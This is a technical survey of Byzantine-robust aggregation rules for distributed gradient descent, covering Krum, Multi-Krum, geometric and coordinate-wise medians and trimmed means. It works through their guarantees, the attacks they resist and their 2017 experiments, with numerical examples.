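# Byzantine-robust distributed machine learning: aggregation rules, attacks and benchmarks from Krum (2017) to 2026

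## Distributed training and why one faulty machine can ruin an average

Byzantine-robust distributed machine learning is the study of how to train a single model on many machines when some of them may send false results. Training a large model takes more computation than one machine can supply, so engineers divide the work among many. At short intervals, a central machine merges their results, usually by taking a plain average, which a single sufficiently wrong input can ruin. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays, skewed local data and attackers who want to wreck the model as possible causes of wrong inputs. The paper introduced Krum, the first of many rules meant to replace the average.

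### One round of training

In this report, a model is a list of d numbers, called its parameters, and a loss function that measures how badly the model does on the training data. The gradient of the loss is another list of d numbers that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this thousands of times. In practice, stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples instead of computing it on all the data.

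With a server and n workers, one round goes like this. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker. Each worker draws a batch from its data, computes the gradient gᵢ on that batch and sends it back. The server waits for everyone (hence "synchronous"), applies an aggregation rule F to the n vectors, and moves the parameters:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

where γₜ is the step size. If a worker sends nothing, the server counts its vector as zero, so silence cannot stall the run. In ordinary training F is the average, and for good reason. If the workers' errors are independent and each has variance σ², the error of the average has variance σ²/n, so a hundred workers together estimate the gradient as well as one worker with a batch a hundred times the size.

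In a data centre, the operator owns the whole dataset and can distribute it at random, so every honest gradient is a noisy copy of the same vector. In federated learning, the data stay with their owners, whose devices act as the workers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives mobile phones and personal computers as examples. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, give the usual reasons for leaving data in place: sending them would take too many resources, or privacy forbids it. But phone owners type different things, so honest workers' gradients differ even when every batch is large. The operator also has much less control over machines that belong to other people.

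### The Byzantine generals, and the trouble with voting

The adjective comes from a story. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked how a computer system can stay reliable when a broken component gives conflicting information to different parts of it. They put the question in terms of generals camped around an enemy city, who communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan although some of them are traitors. (The generals were Albanian in the original title, until a colleague observed that there were Albanians outside Albania.)

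Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if even one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what their orders were. Lieutenant 1 has an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the order was to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He must obey the order if the commander is loyal, and because he cannot distinguish the two cases, he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if he received an order to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. From this case Lamport and colleagues derived the general result that, with unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had published the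 same bound two years earlier in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, which did not use the generals analogy.

The one-third limit does not apply to training with a trusted server. In the story, the traitor does harm by telling different people different things, but a worker reports only to the server. The limit returns when there is no server. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, point out that a peer-to-peer network can simulate a server-based algorithm if f < n/3, using a broadcast protocol that forces each sender to give everyone the same message.

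The standard remedy for faulty computers in general was already to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. Lamport and colleagues knew of no other, except using components that never fail. The vote works only if the healthy processors all start from the same input. Otherwise their answers differ and there may be no majority.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the Krum paper, considered two ways of meeting that condition in distributed training, and both have serious problems. The machines could agree on a batch of data and each compute the gradient on it, but then n machines do the work of one and every batch has to be sent to all of them. Or they could agree only on the update, but then nobody has checked that it came from real data, and a Byzantine machine may have proposed it.

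Partial replication takes less computation, but still a lot. To be certain of outvoting f faulty workers, the server needs 2f + 1 copies of each gradient. With 100 workers and f = 10, every batch goes to 21 machines, and the cluster processes four batches per round instead of a hundred. Work on such schemes continued, and *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) treats redundant workloads as one of the field's two main lines of research. Replication is hardly an option in federated learning, because checking a participant's gradient would mean giving that participant's data to someone else.

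### The attacker, and the notation

Most of the literature assumes the same powerful attacker. At most f of the n workers are Byzantine, and the server may know f but not which workers are Byzantine. Byzantine workers collude and can send any vector. They are also omniscient, meaning that they see every honest vector and know the aggregation rule before choosing what to send. The server is assumed to be honest. Blanchard and colleagues remark that one could replicate the server by classical methods if its reliability were in doubt.

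The Byzantine model assumes an all-knowing attacker because designers can seldom predict how a machine will misbehave, and a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against a bug. Yang and colleagues contrast this with the milder crash-fault model, in which a machine works properly until it stops and never sends anything false. The Byzantine assumption is pessimistic, since a rule that fails against an all-knowing attacker might survive everything it would meet in practice, and the theory doesn't account for that.

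The following symbols keep their meaning throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of workers |
| f | largest number of Byzantine workers |
| δ | the Byzantine fraction, f/n |
| d | number of model parameters, and so the length of every gradient vector |
| σ | gradient noise: E‖gᵢ − ∇Qᵢ‖² ≤ σ² for every honest worker i |
| ζ | heterogeneity: the average of ‖∇Qᵢ − ∇Q‖² over the honest workers is at most ζ² |

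Here Qᵢ is the expected loss on worker i's own data, Q is the average of the Qᵢ over the honest workers, E is an expected value and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The definitions of σ and ζ follow *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020). A worker can halve its σ by quadrupling its batch size, but batch size does not affect ζ, which is zero when all workers draw from the same data and can be large in federated learning.

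The original papers use different notation. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) has m machines, of which q are Byzantine, and lets the Byzantine set change from round to round, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues keep it fixed. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* also has m machines, with a Byzantine fraction α, and uses n for the number of data points on each machine. The Krum paper's σ is the easiest symbol to misread because it measures noise per parameter. The total variance in that paper is dσ², so its √d·σ corresponds to σ here.

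### One worker is enough

Blanchard and colleagues proved that no fixed linear combination of the workers' vectors survives a single Byzantine worker. Let the rule be

F(g₁, …, gₙ) = λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ

with fixed non-zero weights λᵢ, and let worker n be Byzantine. Pick any target vector U. If worker n sends

(U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ

then the honest terms cancel and F equals U exactly. That is the whole proof. The server could protect itself by setting λₙ to zero, but for that it would have to know which worker to silence. Weighted averages fall to the same argument as the plain average, where every weight is 1/n and the false vector is n·U minus the sum of the honest gradients.

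Suppose ten workers train a model with two parameters, and one of them is an attacker. The nine honest gradients average (2, −1), so they sum to (18, −9). The attacker wants the server to use (−2, 1), which reverses the step and increases the loss. It sends 10·(−2, 1) − (18, −9) = (−38, 19). The ten vectors now sum to (−20, 10), so their average is (−2, 1).

The false vector in this example is nineteen times as long as the honest average, so a server that discarded very long vectors would catch it. Yang and colleagues also observe that with many workers the forged vector has to be huge, which makes it easy to spot. Collusion makes this defence much weaker. If four of the ten workers are Byzantine, each needs to send only (−8, 4), four times the honest length, to reverse the step. To stall training, each needs to send only (−3, 1.5), and a vector one and a half times the usual length may well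 pass for ordinary noise. A worker can also do damage without knowing the other workers' gradients. It can estimate the average gradient from honest data of its own and send a large negative multiple of it, or a numerical fault can make it send an enormous vector by accident.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of fragility by an estimator's breakdown point, the fraction of corrupted inputs that suffices to push its output arbitrarily far from the truth. *Distributed Robust Learning* (Feng, Xu and Mannor, 2014) gives the textbook values, zero for the average and at most one half for the median. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have an average and a median of 3. Changing the 5 to a million raises the average to 200,002 but leaves the median at 3. An attacker would have to corrupt three of the five numbers to move the median to any chosen value.

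No aggregation rule can tolerate half or more of the workers being Byzantine. Suppose that five of ten workers are Byzantine, and that the server receives five copies of a vector A and five copies of a vector B. The senders of A may be honest and the senders of B Byzantine, or the reverse. The server receives the same ten vectors in both cases, so it produces the same output, which in at least one case must miss the honest vector by at least half the distance between A and B. The attackers choose that distance. The same argument holds with more than five Byzantine workers, since the extra ones can send either vector. The honest workers in this example agree perfectly (σ and ζ are both zero), so larger batches would not help. Outside information would help, such as a trusted dataset on which the server could test A and B, but in the standard setting the server has only the vectors.

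This is why Karimireddy and colleagues include the condition δ < 1/2 in their definition of a robust aggregator. The method of Chen and colleagues comes close to this limit, working whenever 2(1 + ε)f ≤ n for any fixed ε > 0. However, a high breakdown point guarantees only that the error in each round is finite, not that it is small enough for training to succeed. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* warns that even a few machines sending moderate, hard-to-detect values can substantially reduce performance.

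### Work before 2017

Robust statistics had rules with high breakdown points in many dimensions decades before anyone needed them for neural networks. The best known is Peter Rousseeuw's minimum volume ellipsoid of 1985, which finds the smallest ellipsoid that covers h of the n observations and uses its centre as the estimate (Van Aelst and Rousseeuw, *Minimum Volume Ellipsoid*). *The Asymptotics of Rousseeuw's Minimum Volume Ellipsoid Estimator* (Davies, 1992) notes that its breakdown point is the highest possible for an affine equivariant estimator, meaning one whose estimate shifts, rotates and stretches with the data. The method doesn't work for gradients, because they have too many dimensions. An ellipsoid in d dimensions takes roughly d²/2 numbers to describe, and any d points or fewer fit inside one of zero volume. With a hundred workers and a million parameters, every set of h gradients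 therefore has a minimum volume of zero, and the method can't choose between them.

Feng and colleagues applied breakdown points to computing clusters. Their scheme splits a contaminated dataset over k machines, runs a robust learning algorithm on each, and merges the k answers once at the end with a geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the answers). Suppose the algorithm on each machine tolerates a fraction λ of bad data. If the server averages the answers, an adversary can put all the bad data on one machine, so the system tolerates only λ/k. With the geometric median it tolerates at least λ/2, because bad data amounting to λ/2 of the total cannot push more than half the machines past λ. For λ = 0.4 and a hundred machines, the system tolerates 0.4% bad data with averaging and at least 20% with the geometric median. Gradient descent, however, merges thousands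 of times. Each merged gradient changes the parameters at which the next gradients are computed, so the attacker's influence carries over from round to round. Chen and colleagues identify this dependence as a key difficulty for any proof.

The closest forerunner came from distributed optimisation. Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, a technical report on work they presented at a conference in 2016, studied n agents without a server, each with a private convex cost function of a single variable. They proved that if even one agent may be Byzantine, no algorithm can always find the minimum of the honest agents' average cost. A faulty agent can behave exactly like an honest one with an unusual cost function, so the others have no grounds for ignoring it. If at most f agents are faulty, the agents can still minimise a weighted average of the honest costs in which all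 but f of the honest agents are guaranteed a weight above a fixed positive level. No algorithm can guarantee a weight to more of them. One of their procedures drops up to f of the largest positive slopes and up to f of the most negative ones, then looks for the point where the remaining slopes sum to zero.

Exact recovery requires redundancy among the agents' costs. According to Liu and colleagues, it is possible if and only if removing up to f agents from any group of n − f does not change where the group's combined cost is minimized. Workers that all draw data from one distribution meet this condition, but participants in federated learning seldom do.

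Blanchard and colleagues called Su and Vaidya's work an important step towards Byzantine-tolerant machine learning, but noted that it dealt only with one-dimensional parameter vectors. The largest model they cited had 160 billion parameters.

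## Krum: choosing the gradient closest to its neighbours

Su and Vaidya's agents could drop the largest and smallest slopes because numbers on a line come in an order. Gradients with millions of entries do not, but a server can still measure how far apart any two of them are. Blanchard and colleagues built Krum on those distances. In each round, the server selects the one received vector whose nearest neighbours lie closest to it, and updates the model with that vector alone. The name comes from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire and during whose reign Bulgaria doubled in size. (The authors place him at the end of the eighth century, though he ruled from about 803 to 814.)

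Krum appeared in a preprint in March 2017 and at a distributed computing conference that July. The full paper appeared in December at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. In its abstract, Blanchard and colleagues argue that Krum is the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed stochastic gradient descent.

### Two colluders against the least-distance rule

A simpler rule chooses the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but it works against only one attacker. In that case, a malicious vector far from the other n − 1 has n − 1 large distances in its total, while each honest vector has only one.

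Two attackers can defeat it. Write V̄ for the plain average of the n received vectors. For any candidate U,

Σⱼ‖U − Vⱼ‖² = Σⱼ‖Vⱼ − V̄‖² + n·‖U − V̄‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so the rule picks the received vector closest to the average. One attacker can therefore send a distant vector that drags the average away from the honest vectors, while a second attacker sends a vector equal to the resulting average. The second vector's distance from the average is zero, so the rule selects it. A lone attacker cannot both move the average and match it, because the only vector that equals the average of itself and the honest vectors is the honest average.

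Suppose seven workers train a model with a single parameter, so that each gradient is one number. Five honest workers send 0.7, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.25, which average 1.0. The two attackers send 100 and 17.5. The average of all seven values is 17.5.

| Value | Sender | Total squared distance to all others | Krum score (three nearest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | honest | 10,143 | 0.3125 |
| 0.95 | honest | 10,085 | 0.0875 |
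| 1.0 | honest | 10,073 | 0.075 |
| 1.1 | honest | 10,050 | 0.055 |
| 1.25 | honest | 10,016 | 0.175 |
| 17.5 | Byzantine | 8,168 | 805 |
| 100 | Byzantine | 55,811 | 26,339 |

The least-distance rule picks 17.5. The attackers can choose another target. If they send −11 and −1, the average is −1, so the rule picks −1 and the model steps in the wrong direction.

### Krum's score

The decoy works because its distance counts in every candidate's total. One remedy is to examine every group of n − f vectors and keep the one with the smallest diameter, which excludes distant vectors. This means checking 21 groups for seven workers, two of them attackers, but more than 17 trillion for a hundred workers, ten of them attackers.

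Krum also ignores remote vectors, but it needs only the distances between pairs. For each worker i, the server finds the n − f − 2 received vectors closest to Vᵢ and adds up their squared distances:

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours j of i

Krum outputs the vector with the lowest score and breaks ties in favour of the worker with the smallest identifier. In the example, each score covers three neighbours. The value 1.1 has neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.15 and 0.15, so its score is 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.055, the lowest of the seven. The decoy at 100 no longer affects any honest score, and the score for 17.5 includes the distances to three honest values, all more than 16 away. One worker sent exactly the honest average, 1.0, but had the second-lowest score, so Krum does not choose the best available value in this example.

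Krum uses n − f − 2 neighbours, one fewer than the n − f − 1 other honest workers an honest worker can rely on. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, explain that Krum leaves out one more as a safety margin. This ensures that at least one honest vector lies outside an honest worker's neighbourhood, at least as far away as every vector inside it, which the proof requires.

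The server compares n(n − 1)/2 pairs of vectors with d entries each, so computation time grows as n²d. For a hundred workers that is 4,950 comparisons, whereas averaging only adds up a hundred vectors. Krum is still usable for neural networks because its computation time grows only linearly with d. In *Brief Announcement*, the short version from July 2017, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues contrast it with earlier algorithms for approximate agreement on vectors, whose computation time grows as nᵈ. That may be tolerable for robots meeting in a two-dimensional plane, where d is 2, but not for a model with a million parameters.

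### What the theorem promises

Blanchard and colleagues first had to decide what a robust rule should guarantee. Let G be the random gradient of an honest worker and g its expected value, the true gradient. The honest vectors are independent draws of G. The f Byzantine vectors may depend on them in any way. For an angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, a rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if

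1. ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, and
2. for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the moments of ‖G‖, with exponents that add up to r.

Condition 1 means that a step against the output goes downhill on average. It holds whenever the expected output lies within ‖g‖·sin α of the true gradient g. With α = 30°, the expected output may differ from g by up to half of g's length, and its component along g is still at least half of g's length. Condition 2 limits the size of individual outputs. Without it, attackers could make the output alternate between enormous vectors in opposite directions whose average still satisfied condition 1.

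The definition requires all honest workers to draw their gradients from the same distribution, so ζ = 0, which rules out most federated learning.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which Krum meets the definition. There must be enough workers, n > 2f + 2, and the honest gradients must be accurate enough:

η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖

where

η(n, f)² = 2·[ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

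The angle then follows from sin α = η(n, f)·√d·σ / ‖g‖. In the paper's notation, √d·σ is an honest worker's total noise.

The theorem requires at least seven workers to tolerate two attackers. Twenty workers can tolerate eight and 100 can tolerate 48, so the tolerable fraction approaches one half without reaching it. The Krum paper left open whether a better proof could relax the requirement n > 2f + 2.

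### Why a winning attacker cannot be far away

Krum sometimes selects a Byzantine vector. If both attackers in the example send 1.2, each is at distance 0 from the other and at distances 0.05 and 0.1 from the two nearest honest values. Each attacker's score is then 0.0125, and Krum outputs 1.2. If both send 2 instead, their score rises to 1.37 and Krum selects the honest value 1.1. The proof shows only that Krum can't select a Byzantine vector unless it lies near the honest ones, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues overstate the theorem when they describe Krum as ensuring that the update uses a gradient from a correct worker.

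If Krum selects a Byzantine vector B, then B's score is no higher than any honest worker's score. At most f of B's n − f − 2 neighbours are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. Krum requires n > 2f + 2, so this number is at least one. B's low score therefore limits its distance from at least one honest vector.

That limit would not help if attackers could inflate the honest workers' scores. An honest worker i may have Byzantine vectors among its neighbours, but f + 1 vectors lie outside its neighbourhood. Since only f workers are Byzantine, at least one of these outside vectors is honest, and it is at least as far from i as any neighbour is. The proof can therefore bound the distance from i to each Byzantine neighbour by the distance from i to this honest vector.

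The bound now contains only distances between honest vectors, which the attackers cannot control. The expected squared distance between two independent honest gradients is 2dσ². The distance from B to the true gradient must therefore be at most η times the honest noise. Blanchard and colleagues compare the argument to the median of more than 2f numbers, which always lies between two honest values even when an attacker supplied it.

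### How accurate the honest gradients must be

With seven workers, two of them attackers, the expression in square brackets is 5 + (6 + 16)/1 = 27. This gives η = √54, or about 7.3, so an honest worker's noise must stay below about 14% of the length of the true gradient. With a hundred workers, ten of them attackers, η is about 20.8 and the limit falls below 5%.

Larger batches help, but slowly, because noise falls only with the square root of the batch size. If a worker's noise is as large as the gradient, its batch would have to be more than 54 times as large in the small cluster and more than 430 times as large in the big one.

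Adding workers makes the condition stricter, which is strange because the point of adding them is to reduce noise. η grows like √n when the number of attackers is fixed, and like n when their fraction is fixed. Part of this growth comes from the proof, which adds up the error bounds for every vector Krum might select, even though Krum selects only one per round. The Krum paper leaves open whether a smaller factor would be enough.

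Even with a much smaller factor, the condition would eventually fail, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum, while the noise from sampling small batches usually does not. The paper's convergence theorem avoids this by assuming that the condition holds at every point, which requires the noise to vanish wherever the gradient does. Under that assumption, and some more standard ones about step sizes and the shape of the loss, the gradient converges to zero.

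*Machine Learning with Adversaries* interprets the theorem more modestly. With realistic noise, the parameters reach a region where the gradient is no longer than η·√d·σ, and the paper calls the loss there "almost flat". For the seven workers, this region includes places where the gradient is still seven times as long as the noise, and where ordinary training without attackers would make rapid progress. A flat loss also doesn't mean that the model is good. The attack that led to the later rule Bulyan exploits this by concentrating its error on a single parameter.

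*A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (2020) measured the variance of gradients relative to their size. The small cluster needs a ratio of variance to squared gradient length below 1/54, or about 0.019. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the normalised variance quickly rose above 1, meaning that the noise was stronger than the gradient. It stayed below 1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but a value below 1 is not necessarily low enough for Krum. MNIST was by far the easiest case, with the variance falling below 10⁻⁸ for a simple network.

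In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) tested Krum's condition directly by checking it at every step of 400 training runs under attack. It never held in 394 of the runs. In the other six, all on CIFAR-10, neither this condition nor a similar one for the median held for more than four steps out of 3,000. The variance was often at least ten times too large.

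A run that violates the condition may still succeed, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. But it has no guarantee, and as El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out, attackers can exploit excess noise to make the aggregate point uphill. The measurements, made by three researchers of whom two had also worked on Krum, show that the theorem guarantees very little for the neural networks on which people wanted to use the rule.

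### Multi-Krum

Krum uses one gradient per round and discards the other n − 1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that, when nobody is attacking, this could make training slower than averaging by a factor of n. Multi-Krum addresses this by averaging the m vectors with the lowest Krum scores. Setting m = 1 gives Krum, and m = n gives the plain average.

In the seven-worker example with attackers at 17.5 and 100, Multi-Krum with m = 5 selects the five honest values and returns their average, 1.0. When both attackers send 1.2, it selects both of those values along with 1.0, 1.1 and 1.25, and returns 1.15. Krum returns 1.2 in that case, so averaging reduces the attackers' influence here but does not remove it. Setting m above n − f would be unwise, because with f attackers the selection would have to include at least one Byzantine vector.

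In the March preprint's slower version, the server selects one vector with Krum, removes it from the list and repeats until it has m vectors, which multiplies the computation by m. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for this version when n is large. They also mentioned the faster alternative now known as Multi-Krum, which computes the scores only once, but left its resilience as an open problem.

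Published accounts differ on when Multi-Krum was first proved robust. El-Mhamdi and colleagues present a proof from 2019 that Multi-Krum is resilient in the same sense as Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, write that no theoretical guarantees were available until their own work, which bounds Multi-Krum's robustness coefficient (its worst-case squared error relative to the spread of the honest vectors). El-Mhamdi co-wrote both papers. The 2026 result may well be the first for this newer measure, but the broader statement seems to overlook the earlier proof. According to Bareilles and colleagues, practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum because it performs better in experiments.

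### The 2017 experiments

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020) describe the experiments in detail in their patent application, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*. They trained small networks to detect spam email (the spambase dataset) and to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST). Most runs used a network with two hidden layers. The basic setup had twenty workers, each computing its gradient on a batch of only three examples.

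The 2017 Krum paper tests two attacks. In the "Gaussian" attack, each Byzantine worker sends random numbers with mean zero and a standard deviation of 200. In the "omniscient" attack, each worker computes an accurate gradient on the whole dataset, reverses it and multiplies it by a large factor.

When a third of the workers sent Gaussian noise on the spam task, averaging did not converge, while Krum learned as if there were no attackers. Without attackers, averaging converged faster than Krum, as one would expect with a batch size of three, since the average uses sixty examples per round and Krum's output uses three.

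To measure how much accuracy Krum loses in exchange for resilience, Blanchard et al. varied the batch size and compared errors after 500 rounds on both tasks. Once each batch contained about twenty examples, Krum with 45% omniscient attackers was as accurate as averaging with no attackers. They found a similar pattern with a convolutional network on MNIST.

If this test also used twenty workers, then 45% means nine attackers, which is one more than the theorem allows, and η is undefined because n − 2f − 2 is zero. Krum still succeeded because each score covers nine neighbours. Even if all nine attackers send the same vector, each has only eight copies nearby, so its ninth neighbour must be honest. The attack vector is so long that this one distance makes the attacker's score too high for Krum to select its vector.

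Both attacks send vectors very far from the honest ones, and Krum excludes exactly such vectors. The paper itself calls the Gaussian behaviour "rather mild". Its omniscient attacker knows the true gradient but doesn't use its knowledge of the aggregation rule. A cleverer attacker would stay close to the honest gradients, like the pair who both sent 1.2. The experiments show that Krum tolerates crude faults that make averaging fail, but they hardly test the worst case described in the theory.

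Multi-Krum did best. With m = n − f and a third of the workers Byzantine, it learned the spam task as efficiently as averaging did without attackers. The authors also tested two other variants:

- The medoid is the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others, without squaring. Leaving out the square matters, because remote decoys then have much less pull. In the seven-worker example the medoid is 1.1, the same as Krum's choice.
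- "1−p Krum" uses the plain average with probability p = 1/t in round t and Krum otherwise, to speed up the early phase of training.

Without attackers, Multi-Krum was about as fast as averaging, 1−p Krum came next, and Krum and the medoid were slowest. With a third of the workers sending Gaussian noise, Krum, the medoid and 1−p Krum were about equally robust, and Multi-Krum was more robust than all three.

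The result for 1−p Krum is somewhat suspect. The rule always averages the gradients in the first round, and it averages about seven times in 500 rounds. In any round where it averages, a single attacker could move the parameters anywhere. The variant's survival is more a sign that the attack was weak than that the rule is robust.

### What the reviewers thought

NeurIPS published its three reviews of Blanchard and colleagues' paper, and they disagree sharply. Reviewer 2 found the paper clear and thorough and wrote that it was, to their knowledge, "the first paper that explores this view of fault-tolerance" in distributed learning, though the view was familiar in other fields. The same reviewer had not checked the proofs, and objected that the datasets were small enough for one machine, that the paper did not explain its batch size of three, and that 500 rounds was early to compare errors.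 The reviewer calculated that even with batches of 100, 500 rounds cover only 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST's 60,000. That count is right for Krum, since each update uses only one worker's batch.

Reviewer 2 also asked how anyone would know f well enough to set m = n − f in Multi-Krum. Krum needs f too, because its score sums over n − f − 2 neighbours. In practice, f has to be a guess at the largest number of attackers the system should tolerate. A high guess has a drawback even when there are no attackers, because Multi-Krum then averages fewer gradients.

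Reviewer 1, who said they knew little about the subject, asked how much accuracy one gives up for robustness and whether that loss has a limit.

Reviewer 3 voted against the paper and kept that vote after reading the authors' reply. The main objection was that Krum did much worse than averaging when there was no attack and became useful only when a third of the workers were Byzantine, which the reviewer thought an extremely high failure rate. The reviewer also objected to the small datasets. Spambase has 4,601 examples, and a modest workstation with one graphics card could train on millions without any such protocol. The reviewer argued that someone would need Krum only if they had too much data for one machine and also expected a third of their machines to be Byzantine, and could not think of such a case.

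The reviewer was wrong about failure rates. The published curves compared training with no attackers to training with one third attackers, so they could not show where averaging starts to fail, and the paper's own lemma proves that one attacker is enough to make it fail. Even the mild Gaussian attack from one worker in twenty would add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every parameter of the average. But the reviewer was right that Krum sacrificed a lot for protection against attackers, and that the paper had not identified anyone who needed that protection. The conference still accepted the paper. Two years later, El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that most work on Byzantine-resilient gradient descent used Krum as a benchmark.

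## Geometric medians, coordinate-wise medians and trimmed means

Krum returns a single worker's gradient, so it gives up the noise reduction that is the usual reason for having many workers. By March 2018, two other groups had published rules that combine many gradients while keeping a distant one from dominating. Both groups extended the median from numbers to vectors, one by using distances and the other by treating each parameter separately.

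### Distances without the square

The geometric median, which Feng and colleagues used to merge their machines' answers, minimises the total distance to the n vectors:

y = argmin Σᵢ‖y − gᵢ‖

Chen and colleagues point out that if the distances are squared, the same formula gives the plain average. Squaring makes each vector's pull on the result grow in proportion to its distance, so one vector that is far enough away outweighs all the others. With unsquared distances, every vector pulls equally hard, so a Byzantine worker can choose only the direction of its pull. The geometric median is the point where the pulls cancel.

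The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the received vectors and can lie anywhere between them. The medoid, which Blanchard and colleagues tested alongside Krum, minimises the same sum but must be one of the received vectors.

Suppose that all honest vectors lie within distance R of the true gradient, and that a fraction δ < 1/2 of the vectors are Byzantine. The geometric median then lies within

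R · 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)

of the true gradient. The proof takes a few lines. Put the origin at the true gradient and compare it with any point z. Moving from the origin to z adds at least ‖z‖ − 2R to the distance from each honest vector, and saves at most ‖z‖ on the distance from each Byzantine one. The geometric median cannot have a larger total than the origin, so (1 − δ)(‖z‖ − 2R) ≤ δ‖z‖, which rearranges to the bound. The factor is 2.25 with 10% Byzantine workers, 6 with 40% and 51 with 49%.

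### Median of means

Chen and colleagues did not apply the geometric median to individual gradients. In their method, N data samples are spread evenly over n workers, and each worker computes its gradient on all its local data. In every round, the server then does the following:

1. It sorts the workers into k fixed groups and averages the gradients within each group.
2. It computes the geometric median of the k averages.
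3. It takes a gradient step with the result.

With k = 1 this is plain averaging, and with k = n it is the geometric median of the individual gradients. Larger groups have less noisy averages, but one attacker can corrupt its whole group's average. Since f attackers can corrupt f groups, k must exceed 2f. The paper sets k = 2(1 + ε)f for a small constant ε, so the method needs 2(1 + ε)f ≤ n.

The best k is a compromise, because larger groups have less noisy averages but let attackers spoil a larger share of the groups. Suppose ten of 100 workers are Byzantine and each clean group's average is off by its typical noise. With 25 groups of four, that noise is σ/2, but attackers may spoil 40% of the groups, so the bound is six times the noise, or 3σ. The bound is about 1.9σ with 50 groups of two and 2.25σ with no grouping. Chen and colleagues suspect that some of this trade-off comes from their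 proof.

After about log N rounds, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is of order

max(√(df/N), √(d/N))

Without failures, the best possible error is of order √(d/N), so the method's error is larger by a factor of √f. With ten attackers, the error is about three times as large, and matching the original accuracy takes ten times as much data. If the attackers are a fixed fraction of the workers, adding workers with their own data increases f in proportion to N, and the error stops falling. Chen and colleagues write that a better algorithm or analysis might remove the √f factor.

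*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* points out that the method fails if every group contains a Byzantine worker. This can only happen if f ≥ k, which the prescribed choice of k rules out unless the server underestimates f.

The theorem also assumes that all workers draw from the same distribution, that the expected loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single minimum), and that each group holds more samples than the model has parameters, by a logarithmic factor. Neural networks have non-convex losses and often have too many parameters to meet the sample requirement. The server's computation is modest, growing as nd + fd·log³N per round, compared with n²d for Krum.

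### One parameter at a time

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* analyses two rules that don't use distances. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the n values received for each parameter and has no setting to choose. The coordinate-wise β-trimmed mean discards the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of those values and averages the rest. β must be at least δ, or some Byzantine values could remain at the extremes.

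Treating parameters separately can produce a vector unlike any the workers sent. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change even though every worker sent a nonzero update. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average. Both medians can perform badly when workers hold different data.

In this example, each rule gives a different result. Five honest workers send (6, 5), (3, 2), (7, 0), (3, 4) and (1, 2), whose average is (4, 2.6). One Byzantine worker sends (28, 11).

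| Rule | Output | Distance from honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (8, 4) | 4.24 |
| Geometric median | (4, 3) | 0.40 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (4.5, 3) | 0.64 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | (4.75, 3.25) | 0.99 |
| Medoid | (3, 2) | 1.17 |
| Krum, f = 1 | (3, 4) | 1.72 |

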